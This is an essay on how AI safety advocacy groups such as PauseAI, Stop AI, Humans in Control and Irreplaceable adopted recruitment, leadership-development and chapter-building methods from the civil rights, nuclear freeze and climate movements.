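# Organizing methods AI safety groups adopted from climate and civil rights campaigns

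## The AI safety groups and how older organizing methods reached them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Since 2023, several small AI safety groups have campaigned publicly through protests, local chapters, letters to legislators and, in a few cases, blockades and hunger strikes. Many of their methods come from the American civil rights movement, the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, and climate groups such as 350.org, the youth-led Sunrise Movement and Extinction Rebellion, which became known for blocking roads.

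The groups share a fear that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone, known as extinction risk. Some people inside the AI companies say similar things. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for an October 2026 protest, collects statements from the month before. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly.

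Competition is the usual explanation for why the companies don't stop. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that some executives and officials think the race is inevitable and stay in it because they expect a worse outcome if they drop out. Both writers concede that a company or country that paused alone would not solve the problem. So the groups ask for a rule that binds every developer at once, which only governments can make.

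The groups word the demand differently. A pause would stop developers from training the most powerful general systems until someone knows how to keep them under control, while a ban has no end date. Stop AI, the most radical of the groups, once proposed permanently outlawing any neural network above a set amount of computing power, a limit that dozens of existing models had already exceeded. The word "freeze" comes from the nuclear campaign. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons together, so that her supporters never had to defend a one-sided concession. Just over two years later, about a million people marched to Central Park in New York in support of that demand. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) presents the campaign as the model for stopping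 the AI race, partly because ordinary voters could understand it without learning the technical details of any weapon.

### Why protest came late

For most of its history, AI safety had nothing like the climate and civil rights campaigns. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* lists PauseAI as the only major exception until recently. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the older approach as an "inside game" in which people worried about AI took research jobs at the leading labs, went into government, or lobbied from think tanks. Wealthy technology donors paid for much of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits over the past decade, and describes the recent attempts to reach the public as a change of strategy.

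Safety advocates' direct work with policymakers produced results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency requirements, Britain set up an institute that tests new models, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 included measures the advocates had pressed for. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. In August 2025 the industry's backers launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on candidates friendly to AI.

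Temperament also discouraged people in the field from protesting. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said on a podcast that the people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting." Waging Nonviolence (2025), a publication about nonviolent campaigns, pointed to the speed of the technology, saying that AI develops faster than public awareness of it and that it may be too late to act by the time the risks are plain.

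The argument for going public rests mostly on politicians' incentives. In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference in Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position and then asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think this support is what is missing. A good briefing can persuade a legislator, but she still has to oppose a growing industry on behalf of voters who have never written to her about it. She lacks a constituency, meaning voters organized visibly enough that politicians take account of them. One meeting with one sympathetic legislator is thin evidence that a constituency would have changed her vote, but it does show the kind of obstacle that better research would not remove.

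### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants a pause on the most advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding treaty. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces this demand to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. PauseAI has chapters in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers.

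PauseAI US grew from the same network and makes the same basic demand, but it is a separate organization with its own leadership and approach. Its founder, Elmore, came to AI from animal welfare activism. The group keeps its protests legal and accepts anyone who agrees with its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. Its street protests have often been very small.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so after its leaders refused to let them break the law in protests. Stop AI wanted to end the AI race outright, and it blocked the doors of OpenAI. The group has always been tiny. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a commentary hostile to the group, cites a count of four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers around the San Francisco Bay.

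Stop the AI Race holds rallies in San Francisco. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at one held on the last day of a large software conference in September 2026. The group has since joined the call for a freeze. It also shares speakers with other AI safety groups. Elmore spoke at one of its earlier protests, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

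Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 as a bipartisan US grassroots group. The group wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 presidential election. Its eventual goal is a verifiable international agreement that nobody will develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without strong scientific evidence that humans can control it. In its first months, it formed volunteer teams and gave presentations in several states.

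Irreplaceable is the newest of the six groups and has the widest list of grievances. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and heads of national labor unions launched it in August 2026. It asks for "a say, a stake and a slowdown", meaning public control over how companies use AI, an economy that does not serve only their executives, and a halt to systems that threaten human existence. On October 20 it led a walkout in 50 American cities and campuses, and the San Francisco rally drew about two dozen people, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Its partners that day included the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and National Nurses United, alongside Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race.

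ControlAI, a British nonprofit that started in 2023, often appears in the same news stories. It briefs legislators, advertises and pays popular video makers to explain the risk, but it does not hold demonstrations.

### Organizing and mobilizing

Mobilizing means getting as many people as possible to take a given action once. Organizing means developing people's skills, relationships and responsibility so that they keep acting and lead others. Suppose some parents want a pedestrian crossing outside a school. To mobilize, one of them could collect 400 signatures and fill the council chamber on the night of the vote. To organize, the same parent could find one person in each class to take charge of that class, show them how to run a meeting and question a councillor, and let them decide what to do next. The petition is quicker and may well win the crossing. Finding the class representatives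 takes months, but they will still be there to act on later problems, such as a cut to the school bus.

A walkout succeeds as mobilizing if many people in many places leave their desks. Humans in Control instead judges itself by whether volunteers stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that carry on without close direction from staff. The group says it is too early to tell whether it has succeeded.

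The same event can serve both mobilizing and organizing. Humans in Control planned a day, November 14, 2026, on which volunteers around the country would give a presentation on AI risks in their own towns. Someone who attends has taken one action, while the host has had to find a room, invite the neighbors and answer their questions, and may be willing to do it again. The groups also use the two terms inconsistently. Irreplaceable describes its mission as to "mobilize a broad-based movement," but its *Our Plan* sets aside 2026 for building a base, an organizer's term for recruiting and developing people who will stay involved.

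PauseAI wants both, and da Rui and Fournes defend the mobilizing half against the objection that a flood of clumsy letters persuades nobody. They argue that legislators look at how many people wrote and how much effort each made, and seldom judge mass mail by its prose, while trained volunteers and policy experts make the actual argument in person. But if effort is part of the signal, a tool that lets a supporter send a message in a minute weakens it, and PauseAI also offers such tools.

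### How the methods travelled

Experienced organizers brought some of the methods with them. The clearest example is Jon Warnow, who became executive director of Humans in Control on August 10, 2026. Warnow co-founded 350.org, helped organize the People's Climate March and worked on congressional and presidential campaigns. After growing worried about advanced AI, he found Humans in Control and worked with Gates and the staff before taking over. Gates stepped aside because the job now required building a grassroots organization over several years, and Warnow had far more experience with that. The group says its core strategy did not change with its director, so it appears to have chosen its methods before appointing Warnow and to have wanted someone who knew how to use them.

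Reichstadter came to Stop AI after protesting over climate change and abortion rights. He had worked as a jeweler for 20 years and held a degree in physics and mathematics. In June 2022, after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, he climbed the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington, hoping to set off civil disobedience across the country. Techdirt reports that he moved from Florida to the Bay Area around 2024 to organize the same kind of protest against AI.

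Activists from older movements have brought different lessons to AI safety. Felix De Simone, organizing director of PauseAI US, started out in environmental policy, where he learned to distrust industry. He told Transformer that fossil fuel companies misled the public and that AI safety should not let AI companies set the terms of debate. He also wants to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue in the United States, as climate did. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, opposes any alliance with the wider anti-AI public because he expects it to be overwhelmed by passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem.

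Books are the second route, and PauseAI's 2026 strategy post shows it best. Da Rui and Fournes take three ideas from writers on social movements:

- From Bill Moyer's *Movement Action Plan* they take the claim that a lasting movement needs four roles filled at once: citizens who accept the issue as legitimate, reformers who work inside institutions, rebels who force the issue onto the agenda, and change agents who organize the public. They cast PauseAI as the change agent and leave reform to policy groups such as ControlAI.
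- From the sociologist Charles Tilly they take an account of what makes politicians notice a movement: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.
- From Mark and Paul Engler they take the "moment of the whirlwind," a sudden surge of mass participation that helps only a movement already prepared for it.

The scheme PauseAI borrowed from Moyer affects how it protests. Because PauseAI does not see itself as the rebel in that scheme, it keeps its protests looking mainstream and uses them to show the size and seriousness of its support. Da Rui and Fournes call the scheme a practitioner's heuristic.

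Training is the third route. PauseAI brings volunteers together at an event called PauseCon. Gatherings like this can let people practice skills that are hard to learn from a book. Reading Moyer teaches activists which role to play, but staying calm in a line of protesters while a stranger shouts takes practice. Still, a training is evidence of borrowing only to the extent that its teachers or exercises come from an older campaign, because a group can also train its own teachers and develop its own exercises.

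A method counts as borrowed when the group cites a source for it, or when a person or a training brought it over from an earlier movement. Similarity alone is not enough. In September 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Climate activists in Britain, Germany, India and Australia had also fasted in recent years, but Trazzi told Transformer that his inspiration was Gandhi, so only Gandhi's influence is documented. The climate groups' influence on Stop AI is better documented, because a 2024 post explaining its blockade of OpenAI cited Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion as its inspiration.

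The rule also helps to distinguish adopting a campaign's methods from invoking its history. Irreplaceable advertised its October protest with a photograph of anti-nuclear marchers and the words "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn," though the 1982 event was a march and a rally, not a walkout. The freeze campaign had also built support through local votes. Randy Kehler and other peace activists put the question on the ballot in three Massachusetts state senate districts in 1980 and won 59 percent of the vote, and later ballots reached roughly a third of the American electorate, as Lovely recounts. Irreplaceable has so far taken a demand and an image from the freeze campaign, but its plan includes no ballot measures. The plan runs from a coalition in 2027 through the 2028 election to federal legislation.

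People who take extinction risk seriously draw four conclusions from these older organizing methods. Humans in Control and much of PauseAI want to develop leaders and chapters, because they think politicians respond to people who will still be there next year. Others want to mobilize at moments of crisis, since a shocking event can move more people in a week than years of recruitment. Stop AI chose to break the law and accept arrest, because its founders thought permitted protest was too easy to ignore. Some would not build a movement at all. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a mass campaign on AI would fall into crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and would tie the careful organizations to protesters whom officials regard as cranks.

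## The case for developing volunteers into leaders

In a comment under da Rui and Fournes's post, an Australian PauseAI volunteer describes a first meeting with a politician's office. The volunteer had seen surveys in which about four-fifths of people worried about AI's harmful effects, but a staffer said no constituent had ever raised the subject. The volunteer found this implausible and only later accepted that worried people mostly don't contact anyone.

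If many people already worry about AI but few act on it, more publicity will mostly produce more worry. Groups are short of leaders who can get a worried neighbor to write a letter, bring her back the next month, and eventually teach her to do the same for others.

Da Rui and Fournes report that newcomers are arriving at PauseAI faster than it can take them in, although some chapters are coping. They were asking for money, so they had a reason to describe a problem that money could solve. But any small organization runs into this problem, because an organizer can coach only so many people properly and no AI safety group can pay hundreds of organizers. Once a group grows past a certain size, its volunteers have to train one another.

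A leader in this sense is someone who has taken responsibility for a result, such as a meeting or a chapter, and for the people who help her reach it. She does not have to speak in public or hold a title.

### From Ella Baker to the climate groups

PauseAI uses the term "recursive organising" for organizers training the next organizers. Da Rui and Fournes credit Ella Baker with building parts of the civil rights movement this way. In the 1940s Baker traveled the South for the NAACP, the largest civil rights organization, helping members of local branches run their own campaigns. She thought a movement that depended on one famous leader was weak. In April 1960 she called together students who had been sitting in at segregated lunch counters, and they founded the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Its organizers settled in Mississippi towns and looked for residents who could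 lead their neighbors.

Marshall Ganz left Harvard in 1964 to join SNCC's Mississippi campaign, where he learned organizing. He then spent 16 years with Cesar Chavez's farm workers' union, and later helped design the volunteer training for Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. That campaign trained volunteers to run neighborhood teams and held them accountable for results. Hahrie Han, a political scientist who co-wrote a book about it, told Good Authority, a political science website, that by 2012 some 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 teams, which brought in 2.2 million volunteers. These figures show how large the structure can grow, but they are little evidence of whether it can create interest in an unfamiliar problem, because Obama's organizers had a candidate everyone knew, an election date and a large paid staff.

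Ganz and Han also studied environmental organizing. *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010) surveyed local groups of the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organization, and their leaders. It judged each group by its public recognition, its members' engagement and how well it developed leaders. Money and favorable local conditions helped, but the paper put more weight on leadership and on how the groups ran themselves.

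How these ideas reached AI groups is partly documented. Da Rui and Fournes cite both Han's work and Baker's. Humans in Control calls its structure a "snowflake," a term from Ganz's teaching and the Obama campaigns, but its announcement credits neither. The group seems to have settled on its strategy before Jon Warnow took over, so he may not have brought these ideas to it, though he is the obvious candidate.

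### The ladder of engagement

A ladder of engagement is a planned series of steps that leads a supporter from a small first action to regular work and leadership. Someone who has just watched a video about AI will not agree to run a chapter, but she might come to a meeting. Once she has met people and learned something there, a slightly larger request seems reasonable. The organizer needs to have that request ready and to notice who keeps saying yes.

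PauseAI sets out a six-step "member journey" that begins with hearing about the group and ends with joining a team. Other PauseAI pages describe what people do before and after that. Put together, the rungs are roughly these:

1. **A small action.** PauseAI sorts first steps by the time a person can spare. Five minutes is enough to share a post, an hour to hand out flyers or write a letter, and five hours to join a protest or meet a politician.
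2. **A conversation.** Once someone signs up, a member of the onboarding team invites her to a one-on-one call, according to PauseAI's description of its structure.
3. **A first task.** The caller asks her to act with an existing local group, start a new one, or join one of the international teams.
4. **A regular role.** She signs a volunteer agreement and takes on recurring work. In an older list of vacancies, PauseAI put the job of welcoming newcomers at two to four hours a week.
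5. **Leadership.** She runs a group and answers for its results. PauseAI US asks its local leaders for five to ten hours a week, in which they hold public events, meet elected officials and get to know local activists and journalists.
6. **Training others.** She finds and coaches the people who will lead next.

A volunteer's first step is larger in some cities than in others. A newcomer in a city with a busy chapter can hand out flyers beside someone who has done it before, while a newcomer elsewhere may be asked at the end of a call to found a chapter. PauseAI makes large requests on purpose because it believes people are more likely to act when they feel in control.

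PauseAI's guide for local organizers tries to make the steps smaller. It recommends starting with friends, classmates and coworkers, and always inviting them to a specific event, such as a welcome meeting at the library the next evening. The organizer then talks to each recruit one on one, finds out what they enjoy and offers a role that fits, such as writing to local newspapers or scheduling meetings with congressional offices. The guide's sample meeting agenda ends with everyone saying what they will do before the next meeting.

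Will Petillo, who led PauseAI's onboarding team in 2025, took a less orderly path. He told Haimes (2025), in *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*, that he had no background in activism and joined the group's Discord server partly to argue, because he feared its protests would backfire. At first he mostly watched. He built software for testing AI safety ideas and filmed interviews with researchers, and he turned to advocacy after deciding that policy and economics determine which technical ideas get built. Nobody had planned these steps for him, but a ladder is supposed to make such a path common enough that a group can count on it.

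### The snowflake model

A ladder maps one person's progress, and a snowflake arranges people so that many can progress at once. Paid staff at the center recruit and train volunteer leaders, who each recruit and lead a team. Members of that team may then form their own teams, which gives the snowflake its branches.

Suppose five staff members coach six leaders each, and every leader has a team of eight. The organization then has 30 leaders and 240 team members, yet nobody looks after more than eight people. If one leader quits, eight people need a new one while the other 29 teams carry on. The drawback is that team members may never meet the staff, and whatever they learn reaches them through other volunteers. PauseAI has rules for its chapters to try to limit the resulting drift.

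The German chapter of PauseAI works much like this. A possible leader emerges from a city's volunteers or through local effective altruism groups, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. A full-time volunteer from the national chapter plans a first event with the people there, then travels to the city and helps them hand out flyers. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the other groups. The national chapter supplies meeting topics if the group wants them, and steps in if the leader has to leave.

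Humans in Control is building teams of this kind in states that will probably vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. Volunteers there learn to give a presentation, recruit from the audience and lead a team. The group is also trying the model on campuses, and says in a funding application that its student volunteers aim to open four chapters in the coming school year, starting at the University of Virginia. Each chapter would typically begin with about $2,000 for events and expenses, along with coaching and presentation materials. Two experienced staff organizers supervise the unpaid students who lead the chapters.

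According to the application, the group would move the money to other campuses or activities if the first campuses produced few trained leaders, few returning volunteers or little action. It would judge success by the number of active volunteers, trained leaders and chapters, and by how many representatives the students contacted and persuaded. These measures are a better test than attendance, because a film screening can draw a crowd without producing anyone who will organize the next one.

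### PauseCon and what its alumni started

PauseAI does much of its training at PauseCon. *PauseCon London '26* (Jonathan@PauseAI, 2026) describes workshops that give organizers the skills and confidence to build local groups. About 60 volunteers attended the first PauseCon, in London in June 2025, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. They practiced organizing and public communication, and afterwards the German chapter got about 150 professors to sign a call for the government to back limits on AI. One participant, Didier Coeurnelle, initiated and funded the next conference.

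That one took place in Brussels in February 2026, with about 80 people from 15 countries. Within weeks, according to Da Rui and Fournes, alumni founded PauseAI Belgium, ran the largest AI safety events of the year in Czechia and started a group of volunteer lawyers, who are exploring lawsuits over governments' negligence on AI risk. They also report that the German chapter gained another full-time organizer in that time. PauseAI returned to London later in 2026 for a three-day PauseCon, which 107 people attended, according to the event page, *PauseCon London 2026*.

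This is a good result for a few weekends, if the weekends caused it. People who will cross Europe for a workshop are already unusually committed, and one of them might have founded a Belgian chapter anyway. PauseAI could find out more easily than most organizations because its 2026 London conference had a waiting list. A year later, it could compare what attendees had done with what people left on the list had done.

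PauseAI US runs a separate PauseCon. Its *PauseCon US* advertised the April 2026 event in Washington as the group's first national conference on grassroots lobbying. A participant's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), describes volunteers teaching one another. One local organizer had gone to a music festival to talk to people waiting in line, and others immediately made plans to copy the idea.

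Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, arranged congressional meetings for at least 60 people. One participant was grateful but regretted getting so little practice at arranging meetings, which felt like one of the hardest steps. De Simone's help got more volunteers into congressional offices, but they didn't learn a skill they will need. PauseAI US hopes to grow from about 30 local groups to about 75 in 2026, and each new group will need someone who can arrange meetings without him.

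### Evidence from other movements

Han's book *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) comes closest to giving the method a scientific foundation. She spent two years observing six pairs of local chapters, three pairs from a national association of environmentalists and three from a national association of doctors. The chapters in each pair worked on the same issue in similar communities with similar people, but one was much better at getting members involved. These similarities let Han look for the explanation in what the chapters themselves did.

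*What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a summary with long extracts, reports three differences:

- **Company.** All three high-engagement environmental chapters held events that mixed politics with socializing, such as dinners and bike rides. None of the low-engagement ones did, and they relied more on work that people could do alone.
- **Control.** The more engaged chapters asked volunteers to help plan events as well as attend them. At a less engaged chapter, one leader said a staff member told activists what to do "so that it's easy for them."
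- **Purpose.** Every chapter had standing committees, on which a volunteer could languish for months or years. Two of the more engaged chapters also formed campaign teams with a clear goal and an end date.

Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists* also describes a difference in coaching. Mobilizers taught volunteers technical skills, while organizers also discussed with them what had gone well or badly and gave them moral support. Han treats organizing as something to do alongside mobilizing. Her successful chapters did both, and the people they had developed helped them turn out many more.

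The main doubt is about cause and effect. The less engaged chapters held few social events partly because too few people would have come, so some of what Han saw may be a result of low engagement rather than a cause. She also studied only twelve chapters, which she chose because their engagement differed. Her later field experiments help because she could vary the treatment herself. Messages that responded to people's goals, invited them to open up, and referred to a shared past and a likely future made recipients more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings. But attending a meeting is very different from leading one, and Han measured participation, not whether the chapters won anything.

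AI groups can still learn from the comparison. Supporters share posts and send emails from a web page alone, which resembles the work in the weaker chapters Han studied. PauseAI's drinks evenings, potlucks and sign-making sessions look more like the work in the stronger ones. If Han is right, helping to plan a single evening starts to develop a supporter into a leader, which a year of sharing posts may not do.

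Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer compares people who went through with a dangerous commitment with people who backed out. In 1964 SNCC brought more than 1,000 volunteers, mostly white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and run schools. Publishers Weekly's *Freedom Summer* recounts that local segregationists murdered three participants within ten days. Dozens more suffered beatings and arrests. McAdam located applications from 720 people who went and 241 who withdrew, about a quarter of the total.

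Everyone in the sample believed in the cause enough to apply. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants than those who did not. The two groups differed much less in strength of conviction. Da Rui and Fournes conclude from this that recruits should come through people they already know.

McAdam later followed both groups through their lives, using those who withdrew for comparison. According to Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, he argued that the summer radicalized the people who went and that they helped produce the wave of activism that followed. His argument fits the idea of a ladder because it implies that doing something difficult with others can prepare a person for more. But those who went already had more friends and experience in the movement, which probably explains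 part of the later difference.

Freedom Summer is a poor match for most AI volunteering because its volunteers risked death, and people handing out flyers for PauseAI do not. Friends may strongly influence a decision to go to Mississippi but have hardly any effect on a decision to write to a senator. McAdam's result therefore fits Stop AI's blockades better than a library talk. He was also studying who turned up, so an organizer cannot use his numbers to predict which of those people will become good leaders.

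The sociologist Damon Centola offers a reason why friends might matter for safer acts too. News can spread through a single contact, but a difficult or embarrassing behavior usually needs several, because a person who has seen only one friend do it may still think the friend is odd. Centola calls this complex contagion. In one experiment, he arranged people in an online health community into artificial networks. Registration for a health forum spread farther and faster where people's contacts overlapped than where the links were random.

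Da Rui and Fournes cite Centola's 2018 book, *How Behavior Spreads*, to argue that mass publicity alone will not persuade someone to take a controversial stand in public. A nurse might forget an advertisement about extinction risk, but go to a meeting if her sister, a colleague and a neighbor all bring up the subject in the same month. Da Rui and Fournes also note that social ties can discourage people from taking a stand, for instance if the nurse's coworkers find the subject embarrassing.

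But complex contagion makes recruiting harder outside the circles where AI groups already have members. A software engineer in London who starts to worry about AI may have five friends who are also worried. The nurse may have none, and one enthusiastic volunteer in her town would not provide the reinforcement that Centola's theory calls for, so PauseAI would need several recruits there at about the same time. Registering for a health forum also takes little commitment, so the experiment is evidence for how reinforcement works but much weaker evidence that a local group can turn the nurse into an organizer.

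### How quickly leaders multiply

Around 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI every month. Some of them care more about jobs or data centers than about extinction. The percentages below are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the number of volunteers can fall with each step toward leadership.

| Step | Invented rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to volunteer | | 200 |
| Take an onboarding call | 50% | 100 |
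| Complete a first task | 40% | 40 |
| Take a regular role | 25% | 10 |
| Become a leader | 20% | 2 |

Two leaders a month is a decent result for a small organization. Because the rates multiply, improving any one step by half could add a third. Raising the share who take a call from 50 to 75 percent means 50 more calls every month, while raising the final rate from 20 to 30 percent means coaching ten people better. This is why it makes sense to devote scarce time to volunteers who are already active, even when many applicants are waiting.

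Whether the structure grows without more staff depends on how many successors the new leaders train. Suppose, again using invented rates, that each leader trains an average of 1.2 successors and then steps back. After six cycles, 100 leaders become almost 300 (1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99). If each trains only 0.8, the 100 shrink to about 26. In practice, one extra coaching call a week, or one good organizer moving to another city, could account for the difference between the two rates.

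Keeping leaders is as useful as training them. If half of them stay on from one cycle to the next, each needs to train only 0.7 new ones to reach the same 1.2. The length of a cycle also matters, because six cycles take one year if a new leader is ready after two months, but three years if she needs six months.

The most informative figure an AI group could publish is how many of its volunteers and leaders are still involved after six months or a year. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who join through recursive organizing tend to stay, but they give no figure. They concede that PauseAI had no way of tracking participation before it adopted Activoice, its tool for emailing politicians, and that a database for logging contacts was still in preparation. They also say that some early groups ended when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away. *One year of PauseAI UK* credits social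 events with keeping people active "for months and years," also without a count. It does report that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, but attendance can grow even if most earlier protesters don't return.

The best indirect evidence comes from the French chapter, which has more than 100 paying members and launched ten local groups in about half a year. Each group presumably needed someone to run it. Counting how many of the ten still meet next year would test the method. Humans in Control is still too new to judge. The $75,000 version of its student budget includes $4,000 for data, reporting and evaluation, but the $25,000 version has no such line. A small group can easily decide it can't afford to measure retention, and then keep using its organizers' time without knowing whether the ladder works.

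### Whether a technical subject makes the first steps harder

A Black farmer in Mississippi in 1964 already knew why she couldn't vote. The argument about extinction risk, by contrast, concerns machines more capable than any that exist, and Petillo told Haimes that people in AI safety long avoided the public because they thought the topic was too complicated. If they were right, a volunteer would need weeks of reading before doing anything useful, and most people would never get past the lowest level of involvement.

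The volunteers' own accounts describe nervousness about approaching people, and none of these volunteers seems to have been stuck on how a neural network works. The Australian who met the skeptical staffer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, and described the meeting that followed as "woeful." Da Rui and Fournes recall that some volunteers at the first PauseCon still felt awkward talking about AI risk with their own families. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a young man in Washington whose hands shook as he spoke to his representative's staff, and who came out proud of himself. The work is "not rocket science," according to a software developer who joined in January 2026, went to PauseCon in February and quit his job to volunteer full time in March.

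The groups have found ways to make the first steps easier. Australian volunteers share sample emails and compare the replies. A newcomer can take an experienced volunteer along to a first meeting, or ask one to go instead. The British chapter has local groups deliver a standard talk repeatedly to new audiences. In Washington, a volunteer who knew the technology could pair up with one who knew the policy, so neither had to master both. Petillo thinks a letter to a politician needs only a clear request and some evidence that the writer cares, which takes a paragraph or two. He planned to teach college students the basics of activism, then have them prepare and practice a presentation for their state representatives.

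If Han is right about control, a chapter that hands people a finished script resembles the one where staff made everything easy, and its members may never learn to plan anything. The sensible answer is to give newcomers scripts, then fewer of them as they take on more responsibility. PauseAI UK's online platform, Catalyse, follows that pattern. It shows newcomers a list of actions they can take and leads them toward larger projects. Motivated volunteers can also launch projects and recruit others to them.

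People may also act before they have mastered an argument, if they trust the person who asks. In *I've Got the Light of Freedom*, Charles Payne's history of organizing in Mississippi, the civil rights worker Matt Suarez recalls that country people paid more attention to an organizer's character than to what he said. An AI safety volunteer who is well regarded in her town could recruit in the same way. But the people in Payne's account knew the risks of joining, and they had lived with the injustice all their lives. Somebody who joins PauseAI because she trusts a friend still has to explain the danger to the next person, and she may get it wrong.

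The accounts also come from a narrow group. Besides the developer, the group includes a mathematics teacher, someone who works in IT automation, and a participant in the Washington conference who works at an AI safety institute. Many of PauseAI UK's members had never done advocacy before, but they may still have been comfortable with computers. People who gave up halfway through that first email are unlikely to have written about it on a forum.

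## The case for self-directed local chapters under a shared charter

Coaching spreads only as fast as the coaches can work. Distributed organizing gets around this limit by letting local groups start and run themselves, with shared tools and guidance from a small center. A volunteer in a town without an organizer can download a flyer, open a group chat and pick a date for an event herself.

In its guide for local organizers, PauseAI asks very little of someone starting a group. The founder sets up a chat on whatever app is popular locally, posts the link on PauseAI's Discord server so that moderators can list it on the website, and finds a partner. The guide includes a sample campaign plan, a speech outline, and template emails to professors and climate groups. The founder chooses the goals and the hours, and whether decisions are made by consensus, by majority or by whoever is chairing.

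National groups get more help. According to an older PauseAI page, the organization offers them an email address, website code to copy and translate, design templates, coaching and small grants, while the central organization handles newsletter sign-ups and welcomes volunteers. PauseAI expects these groups to follow its strategy but adapt it to their country.

The method is cheap because a website or leaflet costs about the same to design for fifty groups as for one, and volunteers do most of the other work. Da Rui and Fournes reported in mid-2026 that PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years and had groups in more than 15 countries. That averages about $13,000 per country per year, which would not pay one organizer in most of them. The method is also quick. A year after its founding, PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul, and groups in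 Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo joined the next round in February 2025.

The drawback is that people at the center end up answering for groups they have never met.

### Earlier versions and their faults

350.org began with the writer Bill McKibben and a few young graduates of Middlebury College, including Jon Warnow, who now leads Humans in Control. On October 24, 2009, its supporters held more than 5,000 events in about 180 countries. Each group was asked to gather somewhere, display the number 350, and send in a photograph. The number is the concentration of carbon dioxide, in parts per million, that the climate scientist James Hansen had named as a safe upper limit. Almost anyone could take part without training, and the central organization presented thousands of small gatherings to the press as one story.

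A group that forms for a photograph has no particular reason to meet again. The Copenhagen climate summit ended in December 2009 without a binding treaty, and 350.org later put more of its effort into campaigns that needed lasting groups, such as pressing universities to sell their fossil fuel shares. The day of local presentations that Humans in Control planned for November 2026 is similar in design to 350.org's day of action, and Warnow is a documented link between the two organizations. PauseAI's international protest days also resemble 350.org's, but no source or shared organizer links them to 350.org.

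Becky Bond and Zack Exley, who helped run the volunteer program for Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, call their method "big organizing" in *Rules for Revolutionaries* (2016). At mass meetings, an organizer asked people to stand up and offer to host a phone bank, and everyone else signed up for one before going home. Volunteers also trained other volunteers and ran some of the campaign's systems. They made more than 75 million calls, far more than the paid staff could have managed.

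Phone banks suited this method because every group could do the same task from the same script, and the center supplied the numbers to call. The campaign also gave everyone a goal and a deadline. After Sanders lost the nomination, the volunteers had no election left to call about. Around the August 2016 launch of Our Revolution, the organization meant to continue the campaign, several of its staff members quit in a dispute over its leadership. An AI group has to find its own reason to meet when no vote is approaching.

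Extinction Rebellion went furthest in giving up control. Under what it called a self-organising system, anyone who accepted its ten principles could act in its name without asking permission. Carvalho and Gardner's *Extinction Rebellion*, which draws on interviews with 96 activists in 17 countries, reports that the group's founders wanted to create a brand that people abroad could easily copy. Within about six years of its start in Britain in 2018, the group had more than 1,000 local chapters in over 80 countries.

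Self-direction let chapters adapt the campaign to places its founders knew little about. Carvalho and Gardner found that activists in undemocratic countries tended to avoid mass arrests and dramatic attacks on the government. The American branch added a demand for racial and indigenous justice, and some British chapters then adopted it.

This autonomy also meant that nobody could stop a bad idea. In October 2019, a few activists climbed onto the roof of a London Underground train at Canning Town during the morning rush, and furious commuters dragged one of them off. An internal poll had already shown that most respondents opposed disrupting the Underground, but the activists didn't need anyone's approval to go ahead.

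Some scholars make nearly the opposite complaint, that Extinction Rebellion was hierarchical and sometimes put efficiency ahead of democracy. Carvalho and Gardner think this is partly right but overlooks how many centers the movement had and how often its groups decided by consensus. Both complaints can be true of the same organization, because a few influential people can steer it even without a formal chain of command, and members may then find it hard to tell who is responsible.

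### PauseAI's move from Discord to a charter

PauseAI was also loosely run for its first two and a half years. At the end of 2025, it still did most of its coordination on Discord, through volunteer teams that each had a leader, a channel and a shared folder. Da Rui and Fournes write that about twenty people shaped its direction and that a different subset came to each meeting. Decisions could therefore depend on who attended.

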